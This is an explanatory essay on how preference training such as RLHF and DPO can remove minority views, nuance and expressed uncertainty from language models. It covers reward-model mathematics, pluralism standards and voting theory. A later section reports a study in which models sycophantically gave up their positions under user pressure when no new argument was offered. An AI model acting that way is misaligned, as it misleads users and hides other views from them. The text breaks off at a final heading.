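# How preference training can remove minority views, nuance and expressed uncertainty from language models

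## What preference training does and what it can remove

Preference training is a late stage in building a chatbot. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word, then adjust it using people's choices between answers. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition) gives an example of the effect. An unadjusted model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" produces the right name, then runs on into governors, senators and scraps of web data. A model that has gone through the later stages gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

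Lambert says preference training mostly affects style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. But a caveat or an "I'm not sure" can also pass for a matter of style. If raters dislike such phrases, or if a score fitted to the raters' choices is lower for answers that contain them, training will tend to make them rarer, even in answers that needed them.

Some removal is intentional, though. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception, but wouldn't want the model to assert it in half of its answers. So a narrower range of answers doesn't prove that anything went wrong unless one also knows what disappeared and at which step.

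### One prompt, step by step

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people would raise the minimum wage, 20% would expand education and job training, 15% would introduce a universal basic income and 10% would lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation.

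Before collecting comparisons, the developer fine-tunes the model on example answers so that it answers questions at all. This fine-tuned version is the reference model. The developer gives it a prompt and samples two or more answers, called the candidate set. For example, one might read "Raise the minimum wage" and another "Probably job training, though the evidence is mixed". A rater sees both and picks one. The dataset records the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the rater's reason, so a rater who rejected the second answer might have objected to job training or to the word "probably". InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the template, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert.

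The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number for each answer. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten points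 to every answer's reward would not change these probabilities. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula has a single $r$ for all raters. If 55 raters in 100 prefer the minimum-wage answer and 45 prefer job training, the best fit gives the minimum wage a lead of about 0.2. The fit would be the same if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each picked the minimum wage 55% of the time, so $r$ does not show whether there is a firm minority or only a mild general leaning. With more than two candidates, the reward order in the ideal case follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, chose the term "reward model" with this sort of problem in mind. The term names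 a target for optimisation, which need not be an accurate picture of what people value.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model in training, now called the policy, generates answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

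where $\pi$ is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken in the first term over prompts from $D$ and answers that the policy gives to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is now than under the reference model, then average over the answers that the policy gives. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The number $\beta$ is the price of moving. (Some authors use the same letter for its inverse, so that a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty.)

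In practice, developers subtract the penalty from the reward of each sampled answer, as Rafailov and colleagues describe. An answer that has become ten times as probable loses 2.3 times $\beta$. That is 0.23 points of reward at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.023 at $\beta = 0.01$, the two ends of the range that Slocum and colleagues report as usual. The larger penalty slightly exceeds the lead of 0.2 above, while the smaller is about a ninth of it. Without the penalty, a policy that gave only the single highest-scoring answer would be optimal, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

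Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The trained policy still defines an implicit reward, which equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ up to a constant for each prompt. Someone who audits a DPO-trained model can therefore use the two models' probabilities to calculate how much a hedge lowers that reward, and shouldn't assume that a bias is absent because nobody trained a reward model.

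### Uncertainty, nuance and minority views

An expression of uncertainty is wording that signals that the answer may be wrong, such as "I'm not sure, but I think a higher minimum wage would do the most" in reply to the question about inequality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses test pairs in which one answer opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the other states the same thing without the hedge. Such wording is useful when there is a real chance of error, because stated confidence should match how often the answers are right, which is called calibration. Fein and colleagues therefore want a competent reward model to score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one.

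*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models that caption images, deliberately lowers the reward for excessive hedging, because constant hedging can earn captions undeservedly high scores from the judge. Some hedges go unpenalized, and longer captions are allowed more of them. Beyond that allowance, each extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to 0.607 of its original value. The stated aim is to avoid penalizing occasional, natural uncertainty.

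Nuance means the qualifications, exceptions and opposing considerations in an answer. An example of a nuanced answer is "The minimum wage should rise, but slowly where pay is low, because a sudden rise might eliminate jobs there." The word "might" expresses uncertainty, but the author could be quite sure of the rest.

A minority viewpoint is one that fewer people hold than its rivals in a specified population. In the imagined survey, "Lower taxes on the wealthy, because that creates jobs" is a minority viewpoint. Whether a view qualifies depends on how many people hold it, not on how often a model expresses it. A reference model might recommend tax cuts in 40% of its answers because of a quirk in its training text. The view would still be a minority viewpoint, and training that reduced its share to 10% would make the model more representative of that population.

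An answer can easily express a minority view, nuance or uncertainty without the other two. The tax-cut answer states the least popular view in the survey bluntly and without qualification. "I'm not sure, but I think a higher minimum wage would do most" expresses uncertainty but leaves out what the other 45% think. A remedy that restores hedges could well produce a model that expresses uncertainty but still gives the majority's answer every time.

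A hedge or qualification appears within a single answer, so a reader can check for it there. A minority view can appear within one answer that lists several positions, or across many answers, as when a model recommends tax cuts one time in ten. Slocum and colleagues are describing the second case when they say that a model with 99% of its probability on the minimum wage fails to represent the population. A reader could not see that failure in any single answer from the model.

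### Four links that can each be tested

The statement that preference training removes minority views, nuance and uncertainty combines several claims about different parts of the process. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others and needs its own test.

1. Raters or candidates leave something out. If no sampled answer recommends a tax cut, no rater can vote for one. A developer can compare the raters with the population that the model will serve, and count how many candidate sets contain the view or the hedge at all.
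2. The reward model undervalues it. The test is to score two answers that differ in nothing else. Fein and colleagues did this for hedges with five reward models, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it came without the hedge.
3. Optimisation magnifies the undervaluation. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that a small gap in reward can move a large amount of probability when the penalty for moving is weak; in the exact solution, reward divided by $\beta$ acts exponentially. Training the same model at several values of $\beta$ would show how much of a loss comes from this step.
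4. The trained model shows the loss. Here one gives the same prompts to the policy and to the reference model and compares the answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* cites a number of studies that found less diverse output after RLHF in spite of the KL penalty.

This evidence is uneven. The result on hedges is direct, but it comes from mathematics and general knowledge questions with known answers, so it does not bear on minority political or moral views. The diversity findings mostly concern linguistic variety, and a model could lose variety in its wording without losing any viewpoints, or the reverse.

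Each link in this chain can hold without the others. A reward model could learn to penalize hedges even from raters who like them, if the hedged answers in the data happened to be worse in other ways. A penalty on hedges in the reward model will have little effect if $\beta$ is high enough to outweigh it. A finished model may also lack hedges because the example answers in the earlier fine-tuning had none, so a test of the last link should compare the finished model with the reference model, not with the raw model produced by text prediction.

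Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) already argued in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They also warned that if the reward model and the policy were trained together on feedback about the policy's own answers, features with underestimated rewards would disappear from the feedback data. Such errors would become hard to correct once the policy stopped generating diverse alternatives.

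### What developers use beside human comparisons

RLHF is now one part of a longer process, and AI judges do much of the comparing. These are language models that read the candidate responses and pick a winner. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI feedback the opposite. The switch to AI judges is a concern for expressed uncertainty because human raters who disagree about hedges will partly cancel one another out, whereas a judge with a slight bias against hedges would apply it to every pair.

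Written principles often guide the judge. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022 and still uses for its Claude models, a language model chooses between two answers using principles from a document, and its choices replace human ones in training. In one set-up in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the judge receives Claude's whole constitution and several candidate answers, and has to name the best. The same work also grades answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria with adjustable weights that add up to a reward. Principles and rubrics make the standard visible, but somebody still has to decide what goes into them. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is a product of preference aggregation, and that applying it takes discretion wherever its principles conflict. Small items can matter too. One rubric that Lambert reprints, for a question about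 museum artefacts, credits an answer for "avoiding unnecessary or irrelevant details", and a judge might well count a caveat as an unnecessary detail.

For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use a program instead of a reward model to check answers. There is no minority view to lose about whether a sum is right, but this training can still discourage models from expressing uncertainty. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) changes the scheme to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, where $\lambda$ is a penalty that the developer sets. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is one half for $\lambda = 1$ and three quarters for $\lambda = 3$. Merely stating a penalty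 in the prompt had barely changed leading models' behavior.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model whose recipe others copied, combined the two kinds of signal in its last training stage. It used checked answers for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests. The four links apply to the second part, and to any other training in which a learned score stands in for a judgement that people dispute. For example, no program can check an answer about the best way to reduce inequality, so training on such answers relies on a learned score. The links apply whether the choices behind that score came from paid raters or from an AI judge following a constitution.

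## Deciding which views and behaviours should survive

Suppose a developer compares a finished model with its reference model and finds that recommendations to lower taxes on the wealthy have fallen from 10% of answers to 1%. Whether that is a loss depends on what the model ought to say, which the developer can't determine by comparing the answers. LaCroix (2026) argues more generally in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without knowing for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that anyone who claims a model respects disagreement should specify what the model should do when people disagree, and which people count.

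### Three standards for one question

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model might handle disagreement. One is Overton pluralism, in which the model presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

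In the imagined survey on income inequality, the minimum wage had 55% support, job training 20%, a basic income 15% and tax cuts 10%. If all four policies are reasonable, every answer has to present all four, so tax cuts appear every time although only 10% of people favour them. The survey shares affect only whether a policy is included. "Significant swaths" doesn't specify a threshold, so a team that set the bar at 12% would drop tax cuts, while a team that set it at 5% would keep them. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, since a reader may take four listed options to be equally well supported. They suggest stating the support or certainty for each, but say models struggled to do this.

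Steerable pluralism requires a model to adopt a perspective faithfully on request. If users ask for the case that a supporter of tax cuts would make, every answer has to make that case. The standard doesn't cover answers to users who haven't asked for a perspective, so a model could recommend the minimum wage to all of them and still meet it. Broad labels are a problem because the people they describe disagree with each other. "Answer as a low-income voter" has no single faithful answer, and a model that gives one anyway is stereotyping low-income voters.

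Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. A single answer cannot show that a model violates this requirement, because each of the four policies has supporters. Of a thousand answers, about 550 should recommend the minimum wage, 200 job training, 150 a basic income and 100 tax cuts. Even if the model matched the population perfectly, chance would put the number of tax-cut answers below 81 or above 119 about 5% of the time. A tester who read only twenty answers from such a model would find none recommending tax cuts in roughly one test out of eight.

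This last standard suits a model that simulates survey respondents. It fits ordinary chat less well, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. A model that met it would often express harmful opinions if they were common, and many open-ended questions have no survey data to match. It is also unclear whose distribution of views a general assistant should match.

The choice of population can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model asked to answer for each group swaps the two shares. Over the whole population, half of the people and half of the model's answers favour A, so the error is zero. Within each group, the model is off by 60 percentage points. Checking subgroups would reveal this, but smaller groups have fewer respondents, so estimates of their true shares are less certain.

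The same change in a model can meet one standard and fail another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the apparent drop in diversity after alignment to models leaving out irrelevant and unhelpful content and giving longer responses, each covering what several samples from the base model would have covered. If a model that used to recommend tax cuts in 100 answers out of 1,000 now discusses all four policies every time, it has improved by the Overton standard, but a count of single recommendations would show a loss.

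### What a minority is owed

Choosing a standard is partly a question of fairness, and political philosophers have studied a similar question about voting. Under majority rule, the model would recommend the minimum wage every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry gives two mathematical arguments for majority rule. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are each more likely than not to be right, and vote sincerely and independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, it is about 97.7% (the entry prints 99.97%, which is too high). By the Rae-Taylor theorem, if each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected satisfaction.

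Neither argument carries over well to the inequality question. The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and people who disagree about taxes may disagree about what matters. It also requires independent votes, but raters who follow the same written guidelines may share the same mistakes. The Rae-Taylor theorem doesn't apply to someone who knows that she will be in the 10% again. Both arguments are also about decisions that bind a whole group. A country has to set one minimum wage, but a model that talks to a thousand people doesn't have to recommend the same policy to all of them.

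People who lose vote after vote are called persistent minorities, and they are the hardest case for majority rule. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that neither democracy nor political equality entails majority rule. He thinks majority rule may be unjust and even undemocratic where it permanently shuts out a minority, because its members have no influence. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) goes further and argues that majoritarianism ultimately conflicts with political equality. Su (2019) holds that an ideal democracy should be justifiable even to its "constant losers". Preference training could easily produce constant losers, because one reward model scores the answers to every question, so someone with unusual views on wages, schools and religion might lose on all three.

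Such minorities need not share an ethnicity or an income. Amar (1984) cites libertarians and socialists as groups that American electoral rules had systematically denied fair representation, although people rarely think of them as victims of majority rule. A developer who checks only demographic groups would miss them. But a group with few supporters can still be powerful. *When Should the Majority Rule?* points out that some limits on majorities protect individual rights, while others protect militaries and monarchies. A view with few supporters may likewise have plenty of money behind it or make up a large share of the training text.

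Proportional representation is the most direct answer to persistent losses. In an example from *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025), a group of friends chooses a restaurant by simple majority every week and always ends up at the pizza place. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) analyses two conditions that a fairer procedure might meet. The first, simple proportionality, applies when preferences stay fixed and each person approves of only one option. It requires each option to win in proportion to its number of supporters. Over twenty answers about inequality, eleven would favour the minimum wage, four job training, three a basic income and two tax cuts. The second, bounded dry spells, requires that nobody wait longer than a fixed number of rounds for an outcome they approve of. A model that samples each answer independently would satisfy simple proportionality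 only on average and could not guarantee any limit on dry spells.

Saunders's alternative is lottery voting, in which everybody votes and one randomly drawn vote decides the outcome. Every vote has the same chance of being drawn, so an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A distributionally pluralistic model in effect answers each user by such a lottery. That seems fair to the four groups, but it does little for the person asking, because a user who gets the tax-cut answer learns nothing about the policies that the other 90% prefer.

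Two further principles depend on how satisfied people are with an answer, not only on which answer they like best. The scores in this table, from 0 to 10, are invented.

| Answer | Minimum-wage supporters (55%) | Job-training supporters (20%) | Basic-income supporters (15%) | Tax-cut supporters (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage only | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6.1 |
| Job training only | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7.4 |
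| All four, with reasons | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Majority rule picks the minimum-wage answer, because 55% of people like it best. Maximising average satisfaction picks the job-training answer, which is most people's favourite or close to it. Giving priority to the worst-off group picks the answer with all four policies, which nobody scores below 6. The same opinions can therefore justify three different answers, depending on the rule.

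Both of these principles depend on how strongly people feel, which comparisons don't record. Even if raters gave scores, one person's 6 may mean the same as another's 8. Priority for the worst off is also ambiguous, because the group least satisfied with an answer about taxes might be the richest group in the survey. And a small group that dislikes almost everything could end up choosing for everyone else.

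A duty to give reasons shifts attention from how many people hold a view to the arguments for it. Marmor's *Authority Equality and Democracy* contrasts deliberative models of democracy with aggregative ones, which treat voting as essential. On the deliberative view, an answer should include the warning that a sudden rise in the minimum wage might eliminate jobs if it is a serious consideration, even if only 2% of people would have mentioned it. This is the only position here that directly protects nuance, since a qualification may have no group of people behind it. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which reasons are serious.

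For open questions, the duty to give reasons seems the best of these positions, because a written answer has room for several arguments and the user can weigh them. Proportionality makes more sense where each answer can hold only one view, as in a simulated survey. Majority rule and average satisfaction are reasonable for defaults that must be the same for everyone, such as the length of an ordinary answer. Priority for the worst off works better as a minimum than as a goal, because an answer that one group finds badly unfair is worth reconsidering, however high its average rating.

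### When narrowing is justified

Some answers in the training data don't deserve to survive, because they come from raters who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. Slocum and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to random noise. When disagreement is noise, giving extra weight to the majority removes errors. They suggest this may be why their method for preserving diversity performed best somewhat short of full proportionality.

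A false factual claim doesn't deserve a share of the answers because many people believe it, as in Rafailov and colleagues' example of a common misconception. Other views would harm people if acted upon. Saunders notes that we may want to exclude the Ku Klux Klan because its policies are unjust, not because it is a minority. Popular views therefore have to pass the same test of justice. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano argues that the principle of equality that gives everyone an equal say also restricts what a democratic assembly may decide. A model that denied some people's basic rights in 55% of its answers, because 55% of a population did, would fail the test of justice.

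### Telling disagreement from noise

Careless errors and sincere disagreement could each produce the 37% figure, which makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose the figure means that two raters who see the same pair choose differently 37% of the time. If all of this is careless error, each rater picks the better answer about 76% of the time, and a majority vote of five raters is right about 90% of the time. But two random raters would also disagree 37% of the time if nobody made mistakes and 76% of people sincerely preferred one answer while 24% preferred the other. In that case, the vote of five would hide the view of nearly a quarter of the population about nine times out of ten.

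Since the disagreement rate can't separate these cases, a developer has to collect more information. An easy first step is to show raters the same pair again a few weeks later, because they are more likely to repeat a choice made from conviction than a slip. The developer can also check whether the split follows groups. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, propose low agreement between groups as a sign of "normative disagreement", meaning that people judge the same response by different values. Amar's point about libertarians and socialists suggests grouping raters by their choices on other questions as well as by age or income. Asking raters for a one-sentence reason also helps. These checks can still mislead, since a rater may misread the instructions the same way every time, and a thoughtful person may change their mind.

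Sometimes people disagree only because the prompt left something out, which Bao and colleagues call epistemic ambiguity. In these cases, they recommend that the model ask a question, decline to answer or pass the matter to a human. When values conflict, they recommend that it present several positions or adapt to a legitimate context. A common way of cleaning data is to discard examples on which raters disagree, but this removes both kinds of case. In a pilot with 91 invented prompts and four models, Bao and colleagues judged that only 13.7% of the 364 responses fully recognised and handled the difficulty. In one failure, a model gave a plausible date without settling the definition that the date depended on. The prompts were chosen to show the problem, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

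### Confidence about facts, disagreement about values

The distinction also determines what to do about hedges. The question "Would a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduce employment in this region next year?" has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet, so a model's confidence can be calibrated. A model that says "70% likely" about many such questions should be right about 70% of the time, and training that removes those estimates makes the model worse.

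The question "Is higher pay worth some lost jobs?" is different. People can still feel unsure about it, and someone who thinks moral questions have right answers may hold a view with 70% confidence, but there is no record of outcomes to check that number against. It would be a mistake for the model to turn the survey result into a probability and say it is 55% confident in the minimum wage. The 55% is the share of respondents who support it, and it would be the same if every supporter were completely certain.

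The word "calibrated" can be confusing because Sorensen and colleagues also use it for a model whose answers match a population's. If 80% of a population believes something false, a model that asserts it in 80% of its answers is calibrated in this sense, even though most of its answers are false.

The inequality question involves both a question of fact, whether lower taxes on the wealthy create jobs, and a question of values, how many new jobs would justify a larger income gap. A good answer might say that the evidence on jobs is uncertain but still state plainly that supporters of tax cuts care more about employment, while opponents care more about the income gap.

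### A user meets one conversation

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that standards of this kind describe sets of answers, which no user sees. Imagine that a thousand people who match the survey each mention their favourite policy and then ask the model what it thinks. If the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user, it might agree with all of them, recommending the minimum wage 550 times and tax cuts 100 times. Its answers would then match the population perfectly, but none of these people would have heard a view other than their own.

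Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 two-turn conversations to test whether models change their position under pressure. In each, a user asks for guidance while making a claim that involves values, then expresses displeasure or insists on a stronger version of the claim without giving a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73.2% of the conversations. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of them, did so in 81.4%. Three outside annotators found a principled basis for 18.4% of Claude's revisions and 11.2% of GPT-4o's.

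The study is small, and newer models have since replaced both of these. The user's claim was broadly correct by design in a third of the conversations, so moving towards the user may be right in those cases. Annotators had to code doubtful revisions as capitulation, which lowers the share coded as principled. The paper's headline score, which averaged 0.21 for Claude, is harder to trust because, as defined, it can't exceed the share of second replies that mark a view as partial, which the paper gives as 11.6%. The study didn't test the models' reference versions, so it can't show how much preference training contributed.

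Still, the thousand conversations above show that the objection is logically sound, at least against distributional pluralism. It is weaker against an Overton standard applied to every answer, because each user would then see all four policies. Even so, a model might present all four at first and drop three of them when the user gets annoyed. Applying the standard to whole conversations, including ones in which the user has stated an opinion, would fix this. Steerable pluralism doesn't justify the model's agreement with the user, because someone who mentions favouring tax cuts hasn't asked to hear only the case for them.

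Vishwarupe and colleagues say that measures over many answers remain necessary. A model could politely maintain its position in every conversation yet never mention a basic income to anyone, and only a count over many conversations would reveal that. They also admit that their own test depends on what the annotators count as a principled reason. A strict annotator might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, and so label a revision as giving in if it cites lived experience.

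### A specification to write before training

A team can decide most of this in writing before it collects any comparisons. The example below is for a public assistant that answers questions about one country's economic policy. The numbers in it are choices the team would have to defend.

1. The reference population is all adults in the country, according to a representative survey less than two years old. The team also reports results by income, region and political opinion for every group with at least 400 respondents, which keeps the margin of error for a simple random sample to about five points.
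2. When a user asks an open question, such as how best to reduce inequality, the answer presents every policy that at least 5% of adults favour, with the main reason for it and the main objection, and indicates which has more support. At least 950 of 1,000 sampled answers must include all four policies. A less popular policy gets in if outside economists of different schools consider the case for it serious.
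3. When a user asks for one perspective, the model argues for it as its supporters would, and a panel of those supporters checks the result. Views below the 5% line remain available in this way.
4. When a user asks for a simulated survey response, each policy's share over 1,000 answers stays within four points of the survey, and within eight points for each reported group.
5. Stated confidence in factual claims matches accuracy. Of the claims that the model calls 70% likely, between 65% and 75% turn out to be true. Training may remove hedges only from kinds of claims that the model gets right at least 98% of the time.
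6. The team bars the model from endorsing a view only if evidence refutes a claim on which it rests, or if it calls for violating other people's rights. It writes down the reason and applies the same test to popular views.
7. If a user states an opinion or repeats it angrily, the other policies stay in the conversation. The model may revise its position in response to new evidence or a new argument, and it names what prompted the change.
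8. The team runs every check on the reference model as well, to see which losses came from preference training.

Under this specification, the fall in tax-cut recommendations from 10% to 1% would be a failure in simulated survey responses but acceptable in answers to open questions, as long as those answers still presented tax cuts and the reasons for and against them.

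## Choosing the raters and the answers they compare

Developers can specify which views should survive training, but the model can learn only from the comparisons raters make. Support for tax cuts, for example, can be missing from the data before anyone fits a reward model, either because hardly any raters favor them or because none of the answers shown to raters recommends them. Recruiting raters who favor tax cuts can help with the first problem, but the second requires including answers that recommend them.

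### Answers that no rater sees

Developers usually sample the answers in a candidate set independently from one model, so a view that the model seldom expresses will be missing from most sets. If it appears in 4% of answers, the chance that a set of four contains it at least once is

$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$$

or about 15%. For a set of two the chance is 8%. To get it up to 60%, the developer would need 23 answers per prompt, far more than a rater can compare.

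When a view is rare, the comparisons provide very little evidence about it. Of 10,000 sets, about 1,500 would contain a tax-cut answer, and if 10% of raters support tax cuts, supporters would see only about 150 of those. Rarity doesn't in itself lower a view's reward, because the reward is fitted to how an answer does in the comparisons where it appears.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), a study led from Meta, measured how common this problem is using two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include environmental protection,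 equality and a say in decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", with four short answers to each. Two answers favored opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. About 70% of the prompts concerned one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one answer to each. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average of these scores.

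The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response fell to one side or the other of the balanced answer. People within every country differed widely, but the models' English responses fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of the human scores matched or exceeded the lowest model score on each dimension.

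The other 59% of people didn't necessarily dislike what the models wrote, because the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it would have given that side two of the four options. But leaving it out meant that a typical American, who saw perhaps seven prompts per dimension, would have had about three choices left to average. An average of three choices varies a lot by chance, so some of the apparent spread between people may be noise. With the default answers included, scores moved towards self-expression, although many people in every country remained on the survival side.

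The results on candidate sets avoid this problem because they only require counting model answers. With ordinary sampling, 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional answer and 30% contained at least one survival answer, averaged across models. If every prompt were alike, 4% of single answers would be traditional and 8.5% would be survival answers. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, didn't reliably help, since answers can differ in wording without differing in values.

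### Asking one model for different answers

Zhang and colleagues propose having one model write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, even though neither appears in the instruction.

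One example is the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o began all four of its ordinary answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When prompted for diverse values, it also produced an answer that suggested spending five minutes on the task and another that described slowing down as valuable in itself. A rater who wanted a push to get on with work could then choose the answer suggesting five minutes on the task.

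The researchers tested whether this matters for training by trying to move two Llama models towards each of the four values. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, with three kinds of candidate sets. A GPT-4o judge chose the answer in each set that best fitted the target value. The table shows results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Each figure is the trained model's win rate against the original, according to the same kind of judge, so 50% means no change.

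| Target value | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The judge always applied the target value, so it acted like a panel made up entirely of raters who shared that value, such as raters with traditional values. Even with this judge, the model learned almost nothing from ordinary sets of answers. Combining answers from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied answers.

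The researchers tested three other methods: supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, prompt steering (showing the model ten earlier choices) and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They conclude that all four methods fail on ordinary sets. This slightly overstates the result for survival values, where training on the 21-model sets reached 60% to 65% with the three methods that change the model itself. Diverse sets also did not always help. When prompt steering was used to move the smaller model towards survival values, its win rate was 43% with diverse sets and 49% with the 21-model ones. The GRPO comparison is also harder to interpret than the DPO one, because the researchers often set a stronger KL penalty for ordinary sets, up to eight times as strong, to stop models from collapsing into refusals. A stronger penalty itself limits how far a model can move.

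Another limitation is the AI judge, which scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one on 120 hand-labelled comparisons. Zhang and colleagues point out that their negative result holds even if the judge misunderstands the values somewhat, because training still failed to teach the models what the judge preferred. They consider the positive result weaker because they tested only two dimensions. Neither dimension covers tax policy or expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also no longer current. The results also depend on language, since some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

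A general request for diversity also leaves the meaning of "diverse" up to the model, which may write a caricature of a view it rarely expresses. A developer with a written specification can do better by requesting one answer for each policy, one that covers all four, and some pairs that differ only in a hedge. These requests matter more if the developer plans further rounds of collection with the newly trained model, because a view that has become rarer will appear in fewer sets unless the developer requests it. It also makes sense to keep an ordinary answer in each set, as the researchers did in the first turn of each conversation in their own dataset.

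### Who the raters are

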